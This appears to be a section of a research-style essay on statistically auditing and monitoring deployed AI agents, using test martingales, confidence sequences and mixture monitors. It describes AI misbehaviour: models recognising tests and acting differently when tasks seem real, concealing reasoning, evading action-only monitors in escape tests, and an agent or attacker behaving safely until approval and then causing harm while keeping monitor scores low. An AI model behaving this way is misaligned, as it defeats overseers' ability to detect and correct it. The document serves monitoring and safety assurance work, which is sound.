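An AI agent can react to being observed only if it notices. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which ones came from tests. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a human comparison group and 0.5 for guessing. Both people and models recognised tests more easily in transcripts of agents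 at work than in ordinary chats. Newer models are probably better at recognising tests.

An agent that distinguishes tests from real tasks with an AUROC of 0.83 could recognise 75% of tests while mistaking 25% of real tasks for tests. If it caused harm whenever it believed a task was real, it would do so in about a quarter of its tests, and testers would soon notice. An agent that caused harm only when it was nearly certain a task was real would be harder to catch in tests, but it would also miss many opportunities to cause harm.

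Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that recognising a test had only a limited effect on models' behaviour. This is reassuring about common kinds of misbehaviour, but a small average effect does not rule out rare, serious harm in tasks that an agent believes are real. Suppose an agent caused harm in one in 1,000 tasks that it believed were real and in none that it believed were tests. The two rates would differ by only 0.1 percentage points, and researchers would need about 3,000 tasks that the agent believed were real for a 95% chance of seeing any harm.

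Models also mistake real situations for tests. In some of the 2026 cybersecurity incidents, Claude models attacked real systems while treating them as part of a simulation. If an agent is more reckless when it thinks nothing is real, it can become more dangerous as it grows more suspicious of tests.

Test recognition is a smaller problem for random review of real logs, because the sample is drawn after the runs have finished and gives the agent nothing to recognise. But log review depends on how much the logs reveal. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent models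 more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions.

The models in these escape tests were following instructions, so the results show what they can do but not whether they would choose to do it. The institute also says that other methods cannot yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning. Log audits would probably become less sensitive. If the share of harmful runs that reviewers recognise falls from 80% to 50%, the upper bound from 3,000 apparently clean runs rises from about 0.125% to 0.2%. A company still using its old sensitivity figure would miss this change, so it should retest its reviewers with each new model.

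### What carries over from people to agents

Of the field studies' findings, those about gaps in audit plans apply best to AI agents. A person or an agent can exploit fixed audit dates, self-reported tiers and unchecked kinds of harm, and Chilean vendors found some of these weaknesses within a month. The studies do not show that AI agents would try to exploit them. The harms studied were also common (more than 40% of the uninspected Chilean vendors sold hake at first), so the studies provide little evidence about actions that occur once in 100,000 runs.

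Agents differ from people partly because they can be copies of the same model. Spanish firms near the threshold faced different costs and made different choices, and many did not react at all. If one model carries out all million runs, its copies share the same tendencies, although chance and differences between tasks still affect what each one does. Nearly all the copies may respond the same way, whether the audit plan deters them or leaves a gap that attracts them. An average like Olken's 30% reduction is therefore a poor guide to how any particular model would respond.

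A company can also retrain an agent, whereas a fisheries inspector cannot change what a vendor wants. If a reviewer finds one harmful run, retraining could correct every copy. But the agent may learn to hide harm instead, as with training against monitors. The new behaviour would then appear in all its runs at once, while Chilean vendors learned their tricks over several visits and passed them to only some of their neighbours. Retraining also makes earlier evidence about how the agent responds to audits less reliable.

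The biggest difference between these people and an AI agent is that the agent may lose nothing if it is caught. The vendors could lose two weeks' earnings, the counties could lose highway money, and the village heads could lose an election. An agent that pursues only its current task has nothing comparable to lose, so announcing an audit might not change its behaviour at all. The Indian plants may be the closest human comparison, since most of them had little to lose from an extra inspection and barely changed.

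A company can test how an agent responds to an audit plan by having it repeat the same tasks thousands of times. The company could tell the agent in a random half of the runs that people review 0.3% of logs, and in the other half that people review every log. Software would check the outcome of every run in the same way. If the harm rate were 1% under full review and 2% under light review, about 2,300 runs in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For rates of 0.01% and 0.02%, each half would need about 235,000 runs for the same chance. The experiment would work only if the agent believed what it was told about the reviews, and the company would have to repeat it after retraining the agent.

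## Review that continues after an agent has been approved

The audits described so far each cover a fixed log once, but an approved agent keeps working. Suppose the company's agents complete another 1,000,000 runs every week, and reviewers read a random 3,000 of them. The company wants to approve the agent as soon as the evidence allows, and to notice if the agent later gets worse.

### Why weekly checks inflate the error

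Calculating the fixed-sample upper bound repeatedly gives an agent more than one chance to pass by luck. If a company calculates the bound every week from all the runs read so far, and approves the agent the first time the bound is no higher than 0.1%, the agent passes with no findings in the first 3,000 runs, at most one in 6,000, at most three in 9,000 or at most six in 12,000. An agent whose true harm rate is exactly 0.1% has at most a 5% chance of passing each check, but about a 9% chance of passing at least one of these four. That chance keeps rising with every check, and a company that never stopped checking would be certain to approve the agent eventually.

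Basing approval on only each week's new runs is much worse. If the company approved an agent after its first clean week, one with a harm rate of 0.1% would have a 93% chance of approval within a year.

Statisticians have warned against this since the 1940s, and one called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion", but it is still common. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant.

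### A test martingale for the harm rate

A test martingale avoids the problem. This is the formal name for a betting account like those in the financial audits described earlier. Its balance, or score, starts at 1 and never goes below zero. If the hypothesis under test is true, the score's expected next value equals its current one. Here the hypothesis is that the harm rate is at least 0.1%, which the company hopes to reject.

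The company bets against this hypothesis by backing a lower rate, say 0.01%. After each run, it multiplies the score by the probability of the outcome at 0.01%, divided by its probability at 0.1%. A clean run multiplies the score by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009. A harmful run multiplies it by 0.0001/0.001, which divides it by 10. If the true rate is exactly 0.1%, the average multiplier is

0.999 × (0.9999 ÷ 0.999) + 0.001 × 0.1 = 1

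so the bet is fair. At higher rates the average multiplier is below 1, and the company loses money on average. (Mathematicians then call the score a supermartingale.)

The company approves the agent when the score reaches 20. With no findings, this takes ln 20 ÷ ln(0.9999/0.999), or about 3,330 runs. Each finding adds about 2,560 runs.

| Harmful runs found | Runs needed for a score of 20 | Runs needed if the company fixes the plan in advance |
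|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,330 | 2,995 |
| 1 | about 5,890 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | about 8,440 | about 6,290 |
| 3 | about 11,000 | about 7,750 |

Being able to stop at any time requires about 11% more reading when the record is clean, and more with each finding, but the company doesn't have to decide in advance how many findings to allow. For an agent with a true rate of 0.01%, the review takes about 4,470 runs on average, or a week and a half. A team that read only 50 random runs a week would need more than 15 months, even if the record were clean.

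With the whole stake on 0.01%, the score grows in the long run only if the true rate is below about 0.039%. So an agent with a rate of 0.05% has only about a 51% chance of ever passing, even though it meets the standard. The company can guard against this by splitting its starting stake equally between 0.01% and 0.05% and adding the two scores. An agent with a rate of 0.05% will then eventually pass, but the mixture needs about 3,880 clean runs instead of 3,330.

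The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful run. If they recognise 80%, the company has to test whether the rate of *recognised* harm is at least 0.08%, which takes about 4,160 clean runs.

### Ville's inequality

The threshold of 20 again comes from Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. If a score starts at 1, never becomes negative and never has an expected next value above its present one, then

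probability that the score ever reaches 1/*α* ≤ *α*

With *α* at 5%, the threshold is 20. The reasoning is the same as for gamblers who start with $1, play only fair or unfavourable games, and go home on reaching $20. However long they play, the average amount they take home can't exceed $1. If more than 5% of them reached $20, that money alone would push the average above $1.

The inequality covers the highest value the score ever reaches, so it also covers the score's value whenever the company stops. Managers can look at the score every day, stop because the budget has run out, or read another 1,000 runs because the result is close, as long as they choose each bet before seeing the run it applies to. If they approve an agent only if the score reaches 20, the chance of ever approving one whose harm rate stays at or above 0.1% is at most 5%.

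For this bet the inequality is nearly exact. At a true rate of 0.1%, the chance of approval is 3.6% after 3,330 runs and 4.5% after 5,890, and it approaches 5% as review continues. A company can use a lower threshold if it limits in advance how many runs it will read, as *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) explains. If it commits to reading at most 2,995 runs, it can approve the agent at a score of about 14.8, because only a clean record can reach that score within the limit. If it then reads past the limit, it can lose the 5% guarantee.

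### Bounds that stay valid every week

As in the financial audits, the company can bet against every possible harm rate at once, backing a rate one-tenth as high in each bet. The upper bound is the highest rate whose score has not reached 20. The ranges left after each run form a confidence sequence. There is a 95% chance that every range in the sequence contains the true rate, whereas an ordinary confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing it only at one planned moment.

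After *n* runs, the upper bound is about 3.33/*n* if reviewers have found no harmful runs, 5.9/*n* if they have found one and 8.4/*n* if they have found two. A company whose reviewers found none in the first two weeks could publish a bound of 0.055%. If they found one in the third week, the bound would rise to 0.065%, and if they found no more in the fourth, it would fall to 0.049%. If the true rate does not change, there is at most a 5% chance that any of the published bounds is ever too low.

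*RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021) uses confidence sequences for election audits. Officials confirm the reported result once every value in the current confidence interval is consistent with it. They may then keep drawing ballots for extra assurance without raising the risk limit, and they may switch to a full hand count at any point. Similarly, a company can suspend an agent at any time without weakening its guarantee.

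The method also accounts for ballots being drawn from a fixed pile and not put back. If the hypothesis is that 1,000 of a million runs are harmful, and reviewers have already found two in 3,000, then 998 harmful runs remain among the other 997,000. The company recalculates the fair odds before each draw, though the correction hardly matters with samples this small.

### What approval says about later runs

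Approval rests on evidence about runs from the period when reviewers drew samples. If that period was October, an agent with a low harm rate then could still have a high one in November.

Singh proves how bad this can get when review ends at approval. The theorem compares a safe system with one under the control of an adversary, who might be an outsider tampering with the agent's inputs. It has four conditions:

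- While the adversary is inactive, everything the evaluator can observe has the same probabilities as it would for a safe system.
- The adversary can tell that approval has happened before taking its next action.
- The evaluator cannot withdraw approval and does not inspect later runs.
- The adversary can still cause harm after approval.

The adversary then waits for approval and starts causing harm. Suppose approval permits *H* further runs, the harm rate is *v* under attack and *p* for the safe system, and the test approves a safe system with probability at least 1 − *γ*. The expected number of extra harmful runs is at least

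*H* × (*v* − *p*) × (1 − *γ*)

If the test approves a safe agent 90% of the time, and the harm rate can go from 0.01% to 1%, the company should expect at least 8,910 extra harmful runs in the next million and 89,100 in the next ten million.

The proof is that, until approval, the evaluator sees the same kind of evidence from the safe system and the adversary, so any test that usually approves the safe system must approve the adversary equally often. This holds even if the test adapts to the results or makes secret random choices. A stricter test or a longer trial makes approval of the adversary less likely only if it does the same for safe agents. Singh compares the adversary to the software in some cars that kept emissions low during official tests and let them rise on the road.

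The same reasoning applies to a strategic agent that can behave exactly like a safe one for as long as necessary. This is difficult, and current agents may not be able to do it. But a company cannot use the approval test to find out, because an agent with this ability would pass just as a safe agent would.

### Monitoring that can withdraw approval

The theorem no longer applies if the company keeps watching the agent and can withdraw approval. The company then needs a second test, with the hypothesis reversed. It bets against the hypothesis that the agent's harm rate is no higher than a reference rate, such as 0.1%. Findings now raise the score and clean runs lower it. When the score reaches 20, the company stops the agent permanently. If the agent's harm rate never exceeds the reference rate, Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%.

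A monitor that bets on a single higher rate can miss smaller increases. If it bets on 1%, each finding multiplies the score by 10, and each clean run multiplies it by about 0.991. At a true rate below about 0.39%, the score therefore tends to fall over time. An agent that held its rate at 0.3%, three times the reference, would have at least a 49% chance of never triggering the alarm, and its excess harm would grow for as long as it worked.

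Singh's remedy is a mixture monitor. It divides its stake equally among many rates, spaced evenly between the reference rate and 100%, and adds up the scores. For a deployment of *H* runs, where *H* is at least 8, the number of harmful runs above the reference rate can never exceed

√(½ × *H* × (ln(*H*/*α*) + (1 − *p*₀)/(4*p*₀))) + 1

where *p*₀ is the reference rate. This holds for every possible sequence of outcomes, even if the adversary knows the rule and watches the score. The excess grows roughly with the square root of the number of runs, whereas without monitoring it can grow in direct proportion.

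The formula is loose when harm is rare. For a million runs and a reference rate of 0.1%, it allows about 11,500 harmful runs above the expected 1,000. Calculating the monitor's score directly gives a much tighter limit, with the alarm sounding by the time the total reaches about 1,160. But the square-root limit applies only to harm above the reference rate. An agent whose normal rate is 0.01% can still cause about 1,000 more harmful runs per million than usual without setting off the alarm. Companies should therefore set the reference rate close to the normal rate, but not below it, which would cause false alarms.

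Singh tested the monitor on a simulated banking agent. An AI model controlled the attacks and had access to the monitor's exact rule and, before each task, the current score. The test used 48 matched sets of deployments, each with up to 24 tasks, and a reference rate of 5%.

| Monitoring | Deployments stopped | Security violations per deployment | Tasks carried out per deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
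| None | 0 of 48 | 12.00 | 24.00 |
| Bet on one rate (50%) | 38 of 48 | 4.71 | 16.69 |
| Mixture | 45 of 48 | 3.81 | 12.21 |

The mixture monitor cut violations by 68%, but it also roughly halved the number of tasks carried out. Violations per task fell less, from 0.50 to 0.31, partly because the attacker held back to keep the score down. In 48 deployments without attacks, neither monitor raised a false alarm.

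These results come from simulated tasks in which half of the attacks succeeded, so violations accumulated quickly. In a separate analysis of recorded runs, Singh applied the mixture monitor to attacks lasting only four tasks. The monitor would have cut violations from 2.00 to 1.56 per deployment, and nearly half of the deployments would have ended before any alarm. No monitor of this kind can prevent the first harmful action. Singh says the company needs a trusted constraint on the action itself when a single harmful action is enough to do irreversible damage.

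### When reviewers see only a sample

Singh's bound assumes that someone observes every outcome and judges it correctly. The example company's reviewers read only 0.3% of runs. A run that nobody reads leaves the score unchanged, so the test remains valid, but evidence builds much more slowly.

If reviewers read 3,000 of a million runs, they should expect three findings at the reference rate. A mixture monitor designed for 3,000 observations would need at least 13 findings to raise the alarm at the end of the week. A week with 12 findings would suggest about 4,000 harmful runs in the log, compared with the limit of about 1,160 when the monitor sees every outcome. The guarantee is also weaker, because a sample can miss many harmful runs by chance, so any limit on the total holds only with some stated probability. With full observation, the limit holds for every sequence of outcomes.

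As in a one-time audit, the sample has to be unpredictable, but tiers can have different sampling rates. According to *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (2024), tests of this kind stay valid when the chance of checking an outcome varies, as long as it never falls below a known minimum. When rates differ, each finding needs the same weighting as in a tiered audit.

A very low minimum checking rate makes the test slow. In *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) used an AI judge to choose which of a model's answers people should check. Under Neyman allocation, which rarely checks answers the judge is confident about, people had to check more answers as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. One confident mistake by the judge would have counted so heavily that the test could make only small bets. Their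 own method checks each answer at a rate at least proportional to how far its result could fall below the judge's prediction, and it needed fewer checks than any alternative they tried.

### How long a change goes unnoticed

A monitor that has run since approval can be slow to react to a late change. If the agent causes no harm in its first 500,000 runs, the mixture monitor would allow more than 1,100 harmful runs in the next 500,000, over twice the reference rate. A monitor that bets only on 1% has a similar problem. After 3,000 clean reviews, its score is so low that about 12 findings are needed to bring it back to 1.

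*E-detectors* (2022) solves this by continually starting new tests. Suppose the company opens a new account with $1 every Monday, keeps the old accounts running and adds up all the balances. If the harm rate stays at or below 0.1%, the expected total after 52 weeks is at most $52. The chance that the total reaches $1,040 at any time during the year is therefore at most 52/1,040, or 5%. When the harm rate rises, the newest account's balance hasn't been reduced by a long clean record.

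The 5% limit on the chance of a false alarm covers only one year, and a monitor that runs long enough will eventually raise one. The company can instead limit the chance of a false alarm over all time, but the delay in detecting a change then typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

The table shows approximately how long the weekly accounts would take to raise the alarm, assuming that they bet on the right new rate.

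| Harm rate after the change | Reviews before the alarm | Harmful runs by then if reviewers read everything | Harmful runs by then if they read 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | about 18,000 | 36 | 12,000 |
| 0.5% | about 1,700 | 9 | 2,900 |
| 1% | about 490 | 5 | 1,600 |
| 5% | about 50 | 2 | 800 |

The number of reviews is the same in both cases, but at a sampling rate of 0.3% the agents complete 333 runs for every review. If harmful actions rose to twice the permitted rate, reviewers would not notice for about six weeks.

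Reviewers can respond faster by reading more logs once they find a harmful run. If the rate of harmful runs changed to 1%, reviewers would find the first one in their normal sample after about 33,000 runs, on average. If they then read a few hundred extra logs immediately, they could raise the alarm after about 340 harmful runs instead of 1,600. They should draw the extra logs at random from runs the agents have already finished, because an agent that noticed the investigation could behave well in its next few hundred runs.

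Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, proves a limit on such strategies for monitors that can check an outcome only when it occurs. If the timing of checks depends only on the results of earlier checks, the monitor can't detect a change until its next check, however intensively it checks afterwards. In the worst case, this adds a delay of about one divided by the normal checking rate, which is 333 runs at a rate of 0.3%. Stored logs ease this limit because reviewers can go back to runs they skipped.

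Cao shows that a monitor can avoid most of the wait if a harmful change also alters something it can measure without a check, such as the kind of input the system receives. The change in inputs triggers more checks, but only the results of those checks can raise the alarm, because a change in inputs can make a system better or worse. In Cao's example, a model was trained on income data from California. The inputs from Washington, DC and South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, but the error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. A harmless change in inputs can also lead the monitor to check nearly everything. A company with a small review team could use an automated monitor's suspicion scores to trigger extra reading in the same way, as long as it capped the number of extra reviews.

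The sampling schedule adds to these delays. If the company seals its logs once a week, an agent whose harm rate rises to 1% on Monday can cause 10,000 harmful runs before reviewers draw the next sample. Sealing and sampling every day would reduce this to about 1,400 without giving reviewers more to read.

### Model updates and when to restart the count

Clean runs by one model are weak evidence about its successor. A company should reset the approval score to 1 when it replaces the model or makes any other change that could affect the agent's behaviour, such as adding tools, widening permissions or assigning a different kind of work.

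Each restart gives the company another chance to approve a bad agent, and the risk adds up as it does with repeated draws. *Many Steps into One* (2026), which tests when AI agents can safely reuse stored procedures, deals with this by making each new test stricter. To keep the total risk within 5%, the *j*-th test gets a risk limit of

6 × 0.05 ÷ (π² × *j*²)

These limits add up to 5% however many tests there are. The first test gets about 3%, so approval requires a score of 33, which takes about 3,880 clean runs. The second test takes about 5,420 clean runs and the tenth about 8,990. A company that treats each model as a separate decision could reasonably keep 5% for each, but it should then say that the guarantee applies to one model at a time.

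The company must not restart the score because of a finding alone, since that would discard an unfavorable sample. If it retrains the agent in response to the finding, it can restart the score because the agent has changed, but the next test should still use the stricter limit. Writing down in advance which changes cause a restart makes it harder to invent a reason for one after bad results. The company should also keep old findings on record so that reviewers know what to look for.

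After some changes, the company can reuse old logs instead of starting from nothing. Zhao and colleagues show how to replay the logs under a proposed change, up to the first point where the new system would have acted differently. Suppose the company adds a rule that ends a run when a monitor's score reaches a threshold. Runs that never reach the threshold would turn out as before, and the rest would stop at a known point. The company can then use the old logs to measure how much harm remains, if they record whether each harmful action came before or after that point. In the paper's experiment, leaving out this timing raised the upper limit on harm by a factor of up to 2.5.

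This works only if nothing else changes and knowing about the new rule does not change the agent's behavior. It also fails when the agent continues past the point of difference, as when the rule blocks an action and lets the agent try again, because the old logs cannot show what it would do next. Zhao and colleagues found that a log of 7,200 runs was not enough to decide whether to adopt either of two such rules. When they restored the saved state of each blocked run and let the agent continue from there, they reached the same decisions as a live test with half as many calls to the agent. A new model usually differs from the old one early in a run, so the old model's logs will settle few cases.

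Agents can also change without an announced update, for example because users start giving them different tasks. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) handles this by sampling uniformly within a recent window and bounding the average risk in that window alone. If the example company used the past four weeks, it would have 12,000 reviews, and if none found a harmful action, the recent harm rate would be bounded at about 0.028%. A one-week window would reflect a change sooner, but even if reviewers found nothing, its bound would be about 0.11%, too high to support the 0.1% claim.
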